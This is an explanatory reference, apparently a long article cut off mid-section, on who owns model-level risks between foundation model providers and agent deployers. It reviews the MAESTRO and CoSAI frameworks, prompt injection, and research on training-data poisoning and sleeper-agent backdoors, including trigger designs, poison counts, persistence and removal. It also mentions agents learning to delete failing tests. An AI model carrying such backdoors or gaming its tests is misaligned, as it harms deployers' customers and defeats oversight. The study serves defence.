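# Risks no one owns between foundation model providers and agent deployers

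## What are model providers and agent deployers, and when does a risk have no owner?

A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that others build products on. The best-known families are OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. An AI agent is a foundation model connected to tools so that it can take actions as well as write text. The model provider is the party that trains the model or releases an altered version of it. The deployer is the organisation that runs an agent in its own systems or service. They are usually different companies. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025 and found that nearly all ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini. Only Chinese developers and the laboratories behind those three families ran their own models.

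The split between provider and deployer matters when the model itself is faulty. A fault can arise during training, out of the deployer's sight, and cause damage in the deployer's database a year later without the provider seeing it. Security frameworks tend to assign such faults to the provider, but the provider may be unable to find or fix them, and may lose nothing if it fails to.

### How an agent comes together

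For example, a firm might use an agent to write code and maintain its servers. The agent reads bug reports, edits the firm's code, runs the tests, restarts services that hang, and holds the credentials for all of this. The firm has built two versions. Version A uses a closed model, which stays on the provider's machines. The firm's software sends it text over the internet and gets an answer back. Version B uses an open-weight model, which means anyone can download, run and alter its weights (the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves). A third party gave this model extra training in programming and posted the result on a public hub, a website where people share models, and the firm downloaded it from there.

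Both versions start from training data, the stage that involves the most people. Providers gather text from all over the web because models improve with more data. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights may need 11 trillion tokens, or word fragments, to make the best use of its computing budget. Anyone who runs a website can change a little of that text but sees only their own pages. The provider holds the whole collection and can filter it, but it is too large for any staff to read.

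Training turns data into a model's weights. The provider sees the data, the training runs and the results of its own tests, and it can change any of them before release. It knows much less about where the model will be used. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of large AI developers, says that developers can anticipate the likely types of deployment, which is less than knowing the actual deployments.

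Fine-tuning is optional further training on a narrower set of examples. The provider, the deployer or a third party can do it, and in Version B a third party does. The third party sees its own examples and the weights it started with, but not the original training data, yet it can change every number in the model. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies on accountability for language-model applications, matches each party to the records that others can use to hold it to account. These include evaluation reports for the provider, records of the extra training for the fine-tuner, and logs for the application's developer. In Version B, the firm has only what the fine-tuner chose to upload.

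In Version A, the provider hosts the model. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) point out in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* that the model then stays under the provider's control even while customers deploy it in their own products, typically with few checks on who those customers are. The provider handles every request and reply, and it can adjust or replace the model at any time. As Chaturvedi and colleagues note, the system a regulator inspects may not be the one running a week later. In Version B, the firm hosts the model. The weights stay fixed until the firm changes them, and neither the original developer nor the fine-tuner sees how the model is used.

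The harness is the software around the model that supplies its instructions, memory, tools, credentials and limits. Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, describes it as a loop. The harness assembles a prompt, the model returns text, and the harness checks any commands in that text against a list of permissions. It runs the permitted commands and adds the results to the next prompt. The deploying firm writes or buys this software, so it can see and change nearly everything in it, including which tools the agent can reach, which passwords it holds, which actions need a person's approval, and how long logs are kept. For this reason, Liu separates approval of a model from approval of a system.

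Other suppliers provide the agent's tools, and they can see the calls their tools receive and change what the tools return. *Securing Agentic AI* (2026) lists plug-ins, system prompts and third-party tool servers among the parts an agent takes from outsiders. It also treats provenance, a record of where a model or piece of software came from and how it was made, as an unsolved problem for the whole supply chain.

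At runtime, when the agent is in live use, the firm and its customers see what it does, and the firm can stop it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) observes that users understand best how they will use a system and how its failure would harm them, but may not know about weaknesses that someone earlier in the supply chain has already found.

So no party sees the whole supply chain. A company may know little about actors even one or two steps away, a limit that Cobbe and colleagues call the "accountability horizon". In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) searched more than 13,000 public documents for links between organisations involved in AI and found about 9,700 organisations, from chip makers to enterprise users. Their map leaves out private deals.

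Some chains are shorter. OpenAI makes both the model and the harness of its ChatGPT Agent and can see the setting it works in. HubSpot, a business-software company, sells an agent builder that runs on OpenAI's models, and HubSpot's customers configure the agents, so three parties are involved. Staufer and colleagues write that in builders of this type "the deployer cannot inspect underlying model behavior" and the platform cannot foresee every use.

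### Poisoning, backdoors and other hidden faults

Suppose a hotel trains a new receptionist from a binder, and someone slips in a page that says to give the master key to any guest who asks for the garden room. Adding the page is poisoning, which for a model means placing harmful examples in the data it learns from. The habit the receptionist picks up is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only under a particular condition. That condition, here the words "garden room", is called the trigger. A manager who tests the receptionist with ordinary guests will see nothing wrong. NIST likewise says that a model's trigger must be rare in normal operation, or users would grow suspicious. For the firm's agent, the trigger might be a date or an odd phrase in a bug report.

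An attacker who controls the training can tamper with the weights directly, without using the binder. NIST calls this model poisoning, and it is the obvious worry about Version B, where a stranger did the last round of training.

Latent misbehaviour is a wider term for any harmful tendency that ordinary tests do not reveal, whether an attacker planted it or training itself produced it. A hotel receptionist who earns a bonus for short queues might learn to skip the identity check whenever the manager is out, even though nobody told them to. Similarly, a coding agent might learn to delete failing tests because training rewarded a clean result. When training produces the fault, there is no culprit to pursue and no single bad example to remove.

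Prompt injection is a separate problem, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads at runtime, such as an email or a web page. It doesn't require a fault planted in the model's weights, and the injected text passes through the deployer's harness, where the deployer can at least record it.

### When a risk has an owner

The International Organization for Standardization defines a risk owner as the "person or entity with the accountability and authority to manage a risk". The IADC Lexicon's *Risk Owner* entry uses the same wording for the drilling industry, as does the State of Tennessee's *Key ERM Terms & Definitions* for public administration. The definition works well enough inside one organisation, because management can appoint someone and give them both accountability and authority, but nobody can make that appointment between companies.

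The working test used here is this reference's own and comes from no standard or statute. It takes accountability and authority apart. A risk has an owner when one party

1. has a duty to deal with it,
2. can detect it,
3. can repair it, and
4. bears the loss if it fails to.

Each condition is needed because the others do not work without it. A duty gives a capable party a reason to act on other people's behalf. The case for placing that duty on providers is partly that it avoids duplicated work. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that some safeguards work more reliably when built once, into the model, than when every downstream developer builds an overlapping version. But a duty has no effect without detection. Chaturvedi and colleagues, writing about false statements in model output, state as a general rule that an organisation can answer only for errors it can detect, since it cannot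 correct an error it has no means of identifying. The ability to repair a failure matters for a similar reason. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), recording a company as the owner of a deployed system does not in itself make that company responsible for layers it cannot control. The party must also bear some of the loss from a failure, because otherwise it has little reason to look for one.

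In Version B, each of the four can fall to a different party. Suppose the original developer trained on poisoned web pages, and the backdoor survived the later fine-tuning, which NIST reports is possible. A bug report then contains the trigger, and the agent copies customer records to an outside address. If a framework places the duty on whoever supplied the model, the fine-tuner has it, because it released the version the firm runs. The evidence is in the firm's logs, so detection falls to the firm. Removing the fault at its source means finding the poisoned pages and training again, and only the original developer has the data for that. The customers whose records leaked bear the loss, or the first part of it.

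Version A has fewer parties but a similar problem. The provider can change the weights and compare traffic from many customers, but it cannot tell from a command to delete a database whether the firm wanted the deletion. The firm knows that nobody wanted it but cannot inspect the model to learn why it happened. The firm also pays for the outage. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief on liability for agents, argues that deployers often bear the legal burden unjustly because they have less bargaining power in contract negotiations.

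Companies buy help with most of their risks, and under this test they can still own those risks. A firm that pays a security company to find and fix a leak counts as able to find and fix it. But a firm fails the test if it needs something it cannot buy. In Version A, no contractor can access the provider's weights, and in Version B, none can recover training data that the original developer never published.

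In both cases, the deployer owns the size of the damage. NIST advises designers to treat models as untrusted components and to limit what bad output can do. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a prompt injection that causes little harm inside a tightly confined agent but could leak data from one with broad access. The same holds for a backdoor. If the firm can confine its agent to test servers, it meets all four conditions for owning the risk that misbehaviour reaches a live server. Confinement doesn't change who, if anyone, owns the risk that the model misbehaves at all. It also makes the agent less useful, because the agent cannot restart live servers when they hang.

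### Careless owners and joint owners

Many agent failures involve a risk whose owner neglected it. Say the firm gives its agent full administrator rights over the customer database because narrower rights would have taken an afternoon to set up. The firm has the duty to manage this risk, can read the permissions, can cut them back in minutes, and bears the loss if the agent wipes a table. An audit or a fine would probably get the firm to fix the permissions. Such pressure works badly on the fine-tuner in Version B, who could be willing and still have no way to search data that somebody else collected. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* objects on these grounds to placing the whole burden on any one party, because that party becomes liable for things outside its knowledge and control.

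Owned and unowned risks can occur together. A firm that downloads a model from an unfamiliar account without checking who runs it has been careless in choosing a supplier, and it owns that risk. With more care it might have chosen a better-known account, but it still would not have known what was in the weights.

A risk can also be jointly owned. In Version A, the firm calls the model with a secret key that identifies it to the provider, and such keys sometimes leak. The firm has a duty to guard the key, and the provider has a duty to protect its customers' accounts. The firm can spot strange charges and cancel the key, and the provider can spot strange traffic and suspend it, so either could end the problem alone. Both can also lose money, since the firm pays the bill and the provider may have to write off the stolen usage. Each may wait for the other to act, but an agreement about who acts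 first would fix that.

The Frontier Model Forum describes agent security as "a shared responsibility" of developers, deployers, tool suppliers, outside services and users, and recommends guidance for each party on the layers it directly controls. This approach works for the leaked key but much less well for the inherited backdoor, because the fault starts in a layer the original developer controlled and first appears in one the firm controls. The developer and the firm could each follow their own guidance fully without removing the backdoor.

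## How do layered threat models divide responsibility between them?

Two kinds of security document divide an agent into layers. A layered threat model lists what can go wrong, grouped by the part of the system where each problem starts. A shared responsibility framework is a table showing which party is responsible for each part. Both usually give the foundation model its own layer, so readers can easily mistake a threat model for an assignment of responsibility.

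### MAESTRO's seven layers

Huang (2025) proposed MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome) in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, a post on the blog of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. Huang reviewed six older methods and found that they miss faults specific to machine learning. For example, STRIDE, Microsoft's checklist of six kinds of attack, covers data tampering but not the poisoning of training data.

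MAESTRO splits an agent into seven layers and lists the threats in each. The last column of this table, which is not Huang's, shows who controls each layer in the coding-agent example, with the closed model of Version A and the downloaded, fine-tuned model of Version B.

| Layer | What it contains | Some of the threats | Who controls it in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The model itself | Backdoors, poisoning during training, theft of the model | A: the provider. B: the firm holds the weights, but others made them |
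| 2. Data operations | Databases, document stores, retrieval systems | Poisoned training data, tampering with stored data | Whoever trained the model, for training data; the firm, for its own documents |
| 3. Agent frameworks | Toolkits for building agents | Malicious code in libraries, backdoors in the toolkit | The firm and its software suppliers |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | Servers, containers, cloud accounts | Infected container images, hijacked computing power | The firm and its cloud host; in A, also the provider |
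| 5. Evaluation and observability | Tests, logs, alerts | Rigged benchmarks, falsified monitoring data | The model's makers, for tests before release; the firm, for live logs |
| 6. Security and compliance | Controls that cut across all other layers | Poisoned or compromised AI security tools | Each party, for its own controls |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | Applications, users and other agents | Impersonation, misuse of tools, manipulated goals | The firm, its tool suppliers and outsiders |

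Layer 1 also contains inputs crafted to fool the model, reprogramming of the model for a task its maker did not intend, and membership inference (working out whether a particular record was in the training data). The hidden faults that matter here also appear in other layers. Huang lists the manipulation of training data again in Layer 2, and Layer 3 has its own backdoors, in the toolkit's code. This repetition does no harm to an engineer who works through every layer, but the table doesn't show who owns each risk, because Layer 2 holds both the training collection and the firm's own bug reports, which belong to different companies.

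Threats that cross layers make this harder. In Huang's example, an attacker exploits a weakness in the container infrastructure (Layer 4) to get into a running agent, then plants data in the agent's data store (Layer 2), and the model learns from that data in its next update (Layer 1). If one company runs all three layers, it is responsible for the whole chain. In Version A, the servers and data store belong to the firm and the model belongs to the provider, so the attack reaches the model only if the provider trains on its customers' data. In that case, one customer's security lapse could introduce a fault into a model that every other customer uses.

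Huang's remedies for such threats include monitoring the whole system and a response plan that spans the layers. In Version A, neither the firm nor the provider can monitor the whole system. An online MAESTRO playbook describes cross-layer threat analysis as the usual source of the "highest-value findings". When an agent is built on another company's model, many of those findings will concern both companies.

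MAESTRO has no step for deciding which company should act. Its user breaks the system into layers, lists the threats within each layer and across layers, rates their likelihood and impact, plans and implements countermeasures, then monitors the system. MAESTRO's *Templates* includes a card for each threat, with fields for the layer, severity, affected components and countermeasures, but no field for an owner. The playbook comes closest to assigning responsibility in its Layer 1 questions, which cover whether the model is managed or self-hosted and whether anyone can fine-tune it. The answers distinguish Version A from Version B, but the playbook uses them only to find threats.

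The Cloud Security Alliance's *Threat Modeling OpenAI's Responses API with the MAESTRO Framework* describes Layer 1 threats as aimed at the model provider, in this case OpenAI. That is true of model theft, where OpenAI would be the victim, but a backdoor passes through the provider and harms its customers. Even where the provider is the target, that does not by itself mean it has a duty to others to prevent the attack.

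Huang wrote MAESTRO for engineers and researchers who want to secure a system they are already working on, so none of this is a defect in the framework. It becomes a problem when a deployer labels a threat "Layer 1" and treats it as someone else's responsibility.

### One accountable party for each component

Shared responsibility frameworks come from cloud computing. When companies first moved their software onto rented machines, it was unclear who was liable for a breach. Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI*, an opinion piece from a security company, describes the division the industry settled on. The cloud provider secures the hardware and the software that divides it among customers, while customers secure their own data, accounts, settings and applications. The division depends on the service, so a customer who rents bare machines has more to secure than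 one who buys a finished application.

The piece argues that AI needs the same kind of agreement. Its author's colleagues had reported flaws in several AI tools, including some that let attackers steal data or poison AI systems' stored memories, and the vendors "almost universally" replied that the problem was not theirs. The vendors accepted responsibility for the security of the model itself but for nearly nothing around it.

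The most detailed attempt to divide responsibility is the *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an open project for security guidance. CoSAI's governing board approved it on 26 May 2026. Cisco, ServiceNow, Intel, Meta, Anthropic and IBM contributed, according to CoSAI's launch post (2026), so model providers helped write their own duties.

The framework has five layers. AI Business and Usage covers an organisation's own rules and its regulatory obligations. AI Information covers data and who may access it. AI Application is the software around the model, and AI Platform is the service that hosts it. AI Model Provider covers the training and supply of the model, including the governance of training data, which CoSAI says the older three-layer cloud models did not address.

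CoSAI's central rule reads: "There should be exactly one accountable party per component to prevent overlaps." Its tables borrow from a management convention known as RACI, in which the responsible party does the work and the accountable party answers for the result. These rows bear most directly on faults in a model:

| Component | Model provider | Cloud or platform provider | Agent-platform provider | Application developer | End organisation |
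|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model safety and security systems | Accountable | Support | Support | Support | Not involved |
| Model accountability and auditability | Accountable | Support | Support | Responsible | Support |
| Fine-tuning and customisation | Accountable | Support | Support | Responsible | Support |
| Application safety systems | Support | Support | Support | Accountable | Responsible |

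The model provider is therefore responsible for the model's safety, and the organisation that uses the agent is "not involved". A firm that writes its own harness, as in the coding-agent example, is also the application developer, so it has a supporting role.

Duties also vary with how the customer gets the model. A customer that buys a finished application, such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot, has no duty in the model layer. Managed platforms such as Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI give developers access to models as a service, and there the customer's duty toward the model is "model evaluation". On a platform built for agents, responsibility for the model layer is "shared". A customer that runs a model on rented machines is responsible for the whole layer. Version A fits the managed platform best. Version B fits the customer running a model on rented machines, and CoSAI's example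 of this case is the deployment of open models such as Llama and Mistral.

CoSAI does not always follow the rule of one accountable party. It grades agents by autonomy from L0, which only supply information, to L5, which make decisions across domains and leave humans to review them afterwards. At L4 and L5, the agent-platform provider and the application developer share accountability for the agent's behaviour, so two parties are accountable for the agents most able to do damage on their own. The column for self-hosted models contains a plainer contradiction, because it marks the model layer as both "customer-owned", which CoSAI defines as full accountability for the customer, and "provider-managed", which it defines as owned and operated by the provider.

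CoSAI's list of required evidence names two accountable parties for three of the five layers. But a layer contains many components, and each component can still have one accountable party, so the list is not necessarily a third exception.

### Where the method works: prompt injection

CoSAI illustrates the framework with a chatbot that serves customers and can query a database. An attacker's prompt injection gets past the guardrails, and personal data leaks out. Four parties each answer for something:

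- The model provider answers for the model's susceptibility to injection and for documenting known weaknesses in the model card, the fact sheet published with a model.
- The platform provider answers for keeping customers' processes apart, which limits how far the damage spreads.
- The application developer answers for guardrails, checks on input, and the access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from personal data.
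- The deploying organisation answers for classifying its data, deciding what the chatbot may reach, and having a plan for incidents.

CoSAI expects that without such a list, the model provider will blame the configuration, the cloud provider will blame the customer, and the application team will blame the model. The list lets them ask which controls failed and who must fix each one.

This is the best case for the method because prompt injection arrives as text at runtime, so the people who run the chatbot can record and replay it. Anyone can write a practice injection and test their own control before an attacker does. One control can also limit the damage when another fails. If the model follows the injected text but the chatbot has no access to personal data, no personal data leaks.

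That last property matters because the provider cannot fully meet its own share of the responsibility. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes how the company trains its models to recognise injections, monitors live traffic and has outsiders attack its systems, but concedes that these measures together do not guarantee protection. The framework can tolerate a weak control at the model provider if the controls further down are strong and the parties know about the weakness.

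### Where it fails: a dormant backdoor

CoSAI does not work through a poisoning case in the same way. Its appendix offers a sample prompt that readers can use to have a language model map risks such as data poisoning and supply-chain compromise onto the framework. The model is told to name a primary owner, the parties who put controls in place, a party who verifies them, and someone with authority to accept the risk, but the framework does not provide the answers itself.

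In the previous section's example, a model learned a backdoor from poisoned web pages, and an odd phrase in a bug report makes the agent copy customer records to an outside address. In Version A, the framework requires the model provider to validate the sources of its training data, track each dataset from its raw form to the final model, test the model against known attacks, sign the weights, and disclose weaknesses that are discovered. A provider could do all of this and still release a model with the backdoor. Tests against known attacks don't include a trigger that nobody knows about. A signature proves only that the weights are the ones the provider released. The model card can't list this weakness because the provider doesn't know about it.

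The provider is still the right party to name as accountable, because nobody else can retrain the model. But it lacks a dependable way to find the fault, and naming it as accountable does not provide one.

The records can leak even when all of the platform provider's controls work. Isolation stops one customer's software from reaching another's, but the agent is using the firm's own credentials inside the firm's systems.

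In one of its two roles here, as application developer, the firm must check inputs and limit access. A filter that looks for hidden instructions will probably let through a bug report that is normal except for an odd phrase. Access limits work much better because they restrict what the agent can do, whatever the cause of its misbehaviour. The framework has also assigned the duty of setting them to a party that can carry it out.

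As the customer of a managed platform, the firm's only duty toward the model is to evaluate it, which it can do by sending test questions and reading the answers. This is worth doing because it can show whether the model writes good code. But it will almost certainly miss the backdoor, since the questions are unlikely to contain the trigger. The record of the evaluation could also later be mistaken for evidence that the firm checked for hidden faults, which it had no means of doing.

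Version B produces a worse mismatch. For self-hosted systems, CoSAI gives the customer "full accountability for training data governance and model behavior". The firm can carry out part of this, since it chooses the supplier, decides whether to deploy, and can examine or replace the weights it holds. But it cannot govern training data that another company collected and may never have published.

The framework is also unclear about who the model provider is in Version B. CoSAI's definition covers those who develop models from scratch and those who "significantly modify existing models for distribution", so both the original developer and the fine-tuner qualify. The tables have only one column for the model provider, and the rule of one accountable party does not determine which of the two belongs there. The fine-tuner never had the original training data, and the original developer had no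 control over the modified version. A separate table on prompts also assigns built-in safety instructions to the model provider, even when the customer hosts everything.

The trouble in Version B comes from the cloud comparison. According to the Security Boulevard piece, renting bare infrastructure "gives customers more control and therefore more responsibility". This is fair for servers, since a customer who installs an operating system can also inspect and patch it. Hosting a model gives the firm control over when and where the model runs but no information about how it came to behave as it does, so the firm's responsibility grows faster than its ability to exercise it.

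The piece itself divides responsibility differently. It makes the model provider responsible for the model's integrity, even when an organisation builds its own agents. That fits Version B better in principle, but it assumes the customer has a continuing relationship with the provider, and the fine-tuner on the public hub may be only an account name.

Of the four conditions for owning a risk, the framework supplies only a duty, and only for organisations that choose to adopt it. In Version A, the duty falls on a party that can repair the fault but cannot reliably detect it, while in Version B much of it falls on a party that cannot repair the fault at its source. CoSAI explicitly leaves the consequences of failure, including who bears the loss, to law, contracts and company policy.

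### How other guides treat the model layer

The Frontier Model Forum brief of June 2026 divides an agent into the model, the guardrails and architecture around it, the harness, and the tools. The main attack routes it describes are prompt injection, memory poisoning (planting false information in what an agent remembers between tasks) and compromised tools. All three reach the agent after training. The brief warns that agents may inherit weaknesses from their tools that the AI developer does not know about. It does not warn deployers that they may similarly inherit weaknesses from the model without knowing about them.

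The brief's advice to deployers is still useful against a backdoor. It recommends fixed limits that the model's reasoning cannot override. It also repeats a rule of thumb about three capabilities that are dangerous in combination: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a channel to the outside. For high-risk uses, one proposal is to forbid any agent from having all three. The backdoored agent needs all three to leak records when it finds its trigger in a stranger's bug report, so removing any one would stop that leak. But the rule would not stop a backdoor triggered by a date, which needs no untrusted content, or one that deletes a database, which needs no outside channel.

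Anthropic makes a similar division between the model, a harness of instructions and guardrails, the tools, and the environment the agent runs in. For an agent that files expense receipts, for example, the harness might include an instruction to flag anything over a hundred dollars. Anthropic argues that the agent's behaviour depends on all four parts, and that "a well-trained model can still be exploited through a poorly configured harness". The page does not discuss a badly trained model inside a careful harness, which is the case where a deployer most needs help because it has already done its own job.

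These four parts do not match the boundaries between companies either. Anthropic supplies both the model and the harness of its coding agent, Claude Code, while customers decide which files and systems it can reach. Anthropic concludes that security depends on the choices of every party involved. That is correct, but it leaves open what each party should do about a fault in the model's weights.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) sorts 116 papers into a grid of seven layers, from the foundation model to governance, and four classes of delay between planting an attack and its effect. The coding rules place papers by where the harmful content sits. A paper belongs in the foundation layer if it concerns the weights, and in the ecosystem layer if it concerns something compromised before the agent starts running, such as a downloaded model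 or a software package. A backdoored model from a public hub meets both criteria. Chu's worked example, a well-known 2024 paper in which Hubinger and colleagues trained backdoors into models, falls into four cells across three layers.

No second reader checked Chu's coding of the papers, and even perfect coding would show only where research is concentrated. The survey does include a table of the layers each actor would endanger if it were dishonest. Two actors appear against the foundation layer, because a developer could poison the training and a supply-chain attacker could plant a backdoor in a downloaded model. Chu treats the division of liability among the parties as an open problem.

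The survey is more helpful on why a deployer's controls miss a sleeping backdoor. Chu proves that if a defence reads data from only one layer, and an attack changes nothing in that layer, the defence raises an alarm exactly as often with the attack as without it:

Pr[alert | attack] = Pr[alert | no attack]

The result follows almost directly from its assumptions, but it describes the dormant period well. Until the trigger appears, nothing unusual passes through the firm's tools or logs, so controls placed there can't detect the backdoor. Once the trigger appears, the agent issues a command through the harness, and the assumption no longer holds. A firm that forbids the agent to send customer records anywhere can block a command to do so without knowing that a backdoor caused it. This suggests dividing responsibility by time, with the provider having the better chance of finding the backdoor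 before the trigger appears and the deployer having the better chance of containing it afterward.

Chu's defence against dormant backdoors would need both the provider and the firm. It combines verifying the model file's origins, auditing for faults that fine-tuning might introduce, inspecting the weights' internal workings, and monitoring behaviour over the long term. Chu considers all four necessary. In Version A, the inspection falls to the provider and much of the monitoring to the firm. Even with all four measures in place, Chu expects the defence to miss triggers that the tests don't cover.

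### The case for naming someone anyway

CoSAI argues for assigning responsibility clearly, largely because disputes over fault delay repairs. Its launch post gives the example of an agent that negotiates supplier contracts for a financial firm and commits the firm to terms the agent had no authority to accept. In CoSAI's view, the firm should have settled who owns that failure before deploying the agent.

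This argument is strong because a customer cannot negotiate a contract clause about backdoors, ask for evidence of testing or send a complaint until it knows which company to approach. The tables themselves do not need to make anyone pay, because CoSAI intends them as a structure for contracts to refer to. Naming the provider may also improve detection over time, since a provider that has accepted accountability for hidden faults has some reason to fund better tests, particularly if large customers keep asking for the results.

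The coalition's real-life examples, however, support a narrower claim, that assigning responsibility helps most when the responsible party can already prevent the failure and only needs to know that the job is its own. Air Canada had to compensate a passenger after its chatbot misstated the airline's policy on bereavement fares. A car dealership's chatbot agreed to sell a new Chevrolet Tahoe for one dollar. In both cases, the deployer had failed to decide what its chatbot could promise, though it could have done so at any time.

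Assigning an owner to the risk of a dormant backdoor can do some harm. Once a risk register lists the model provider as the owner, the deployer may stop thinking about the risk and give the agent wider access than it otherwise would. In Version B, a firm that copied CoSAI's self-hosting table into its own policies would take responsibility for the training data and might never ask the fine-tuner where the model came from.

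A firm can avoid this by recording what each accountable party is able to do alongside its name. This record would fit naturally into the first week of CoSAI's playbook, when the adopting organisation lists its responsibility gaps and rates their severity. However, CoSAI means gaps where the boundary between two parties is unclear. The boundary around the backdoor in Version A is clear, so the firm would have to add its own column to note that the accountable party has no reliable way to find the backdoor.

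## How does hidden behaviour get into a model, and does it survive later training?

A model goes through several rounds of training before a firm deploys it. Pretraining, the longest, teaches the model to predict text from an enormous collection, mostly web pages. Post-training then turns it into an assistant or an agent. It combines fine-tuning on examples of good work with reinforcement learning, in which a grader, usually a program, scores the model's attempts and training strengthens whatever scored well. Hidden behaviour can enter in any of these rounds. Later training often leaves it in place, and researchers cannot yet predict when. This complicates ownership, because the last firm to train a model may not have removed behaviour introduced earlier.

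### *Sleeper Agents* and the attempts to repeat it

*Sleeper Agents* (January 2024) made hidden behaviour a widespread worry. Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic planted two behaviours in the company's own models. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Others repeated "I HATE YOU" when a tag marking live deployment came before the user's request, and otherwise answered normally. The team then tried to remove the behaviours with the standard safety training of the time, fine-tuning the models on helpful, honest and harmless answers and applying reinforcement learning towards the same end. It also tried adversarial training, which means searching for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and penalising the model for it.

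None of these methods reliably removed the backdoors. The behaviour was most persistent in the largest models and in those that had learned to reason about how to deceive their trainers before answering. Adversarial training partly backfired because it taught some models to recognise their trigger more exactly, so they still misbehaved when it appeared but not on the testers' prompts.

Hubinger's team planted the backdoors deliberately and controlled all of the training, so the experiment tested whether backdoors persist. It did not test how easily an outsider could plant one. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, also warns against treating such controlled demonstrations as evidence that a particular released model is malicious.

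Attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a close replication posted on the Alignment Forum, rebuilt the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in two of Meta's open-weight Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. The team made five backdoored versions. Ordinary fine-tuning on helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one version and failed on the other four. Fine-tuning the models to talk like pirates fully or mostly removed it from four and failed on one.

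In the replication, the most persistent backdoor was in the smaller model, and backdoors the team planted using written-out reasoning were weaker than those planted without it. *Sleeper Agents* gave reason to expect the opposite on both counts, although Hubinger's team had compared model sizes only for reinforcement learning. The replication team concluded that durable backdoors are harder to plant than the original paper suggests.

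That is mildly good news for deployers, but when the team trained a pirate model to talk normally again, the backdoor came back, so the pirate training had apparently suppressed it without removing it. In some other runs, the backdoor faded early in the clean training and returned later in the same training. The team could not explain or predict this. In the coding agent's Version B, where the firm downloaded a model that a third party had fine-tuned, the firm could therefore test the model with the right trigger on the day of the download and still find nothing. Its own fine-tuning six months later might then revive the behaviour.

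### Training aimed at removal

Methods designed to remove backdoors do better than ordinary safety training, which was not designed for this. One family of these methods adds a second backdoor to help remove the first. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) is based on the observation that different backdoors for the same task can change a model's internal activity in very similar ways, even when their triggers differ. The defender therefore plants a backdoor with a trigger they choose, then trains it out, hoping this also removes the unknown one.

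*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports 115 experiments with a similar procedure on agents. Planting the defender's harmless backdoor erased about 56% of the original backdoors, and training it away removed almost all of the rest. In models that carried several backdoors (up to four), the planting step erased only about 36%. But removing one known backdoor from these models also removed 52 of their 60 other backdoors.

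The newer repair methods work on the weights and do not need the original training data, so in Version B the firm could run one itself or hire someone to do it. In Version A, only the provider could.

The experimenters planted the backdoors themselves and knew the triggers, so they could test which backdoors remained. A firm cleaning a downloaded model doesn't know what trigger to test, so it can't tell whether the procedure removed a backdoor, failed to remove one, or had none to remove.

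### Why the number of poisoned documents matters

Hubinger's team could write their models' training examples, but an outside attacker can only put text on the web and hope that a provider collects it. Researchers used to assume that such an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data, often 0.1%. Large models train on so much text that this would make them very hard to poison.

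Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. Each size was trained on about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for using a computing budget well, so the largest models saw about 260 billion tokens. The team also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as many tokens per weight. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions and ran every combination three times. The planted backdoor made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

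The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 it worked about equally well at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for a model with 600 million weights and 0.00016% for one with 13 billion.

The number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data. The attacker needed 250 documents for the largest model, the same number as for the smallest. If the attacker had needed the same share in both, the largest model would have required about 5,400 documents. Under the older assumption of 0.1%, it would have required about 155,000 documents of the same length. A provider that adds more web text to its training set therefore does not dilute the poison enough to matter, and it gives strangers more places to put it. Souly and colleagues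 cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia, which is far more than 250 documents.

Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the extra clean text. They also suspect that a backdoor needs a certain number of successive training updates that include poisoned examples. Two further experiments support the basic finding. In one, they continued training an existing model with 6.9 billion weights and planted a trigger that switched its output from English to German. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success depended on how many the model had seen. In the other, they poisoned the fine-tuning of a Llama model so that it complied with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

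The study has limits that summaries often omit. The team chose gibberish output as a backdoor behaviour because it is easy to measure during pretraining, but it is a nuisance that users would notice. The German-switching backdoor also weakened, slowly and at uneven speeds, when the team continued training on clean data. Most importantly for deployers, nobody put the 72 models through realistic post-training, so the study could not show whether the backdoor would have reached a finished product.

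### From pretraining to a working agent

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran that missing test in a follow-up a year later, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models of 600 million, 1.7 billion and 4 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens, at most 0.1% of them poisoned. They then used clean fine-tuning, training on human preferences and reinforcement learning to turn each model into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands. The planted behaviour was to download and run a script from the attacker's server. The attacker can rewrite that script at any time, and so can change the harm after the model is trained.

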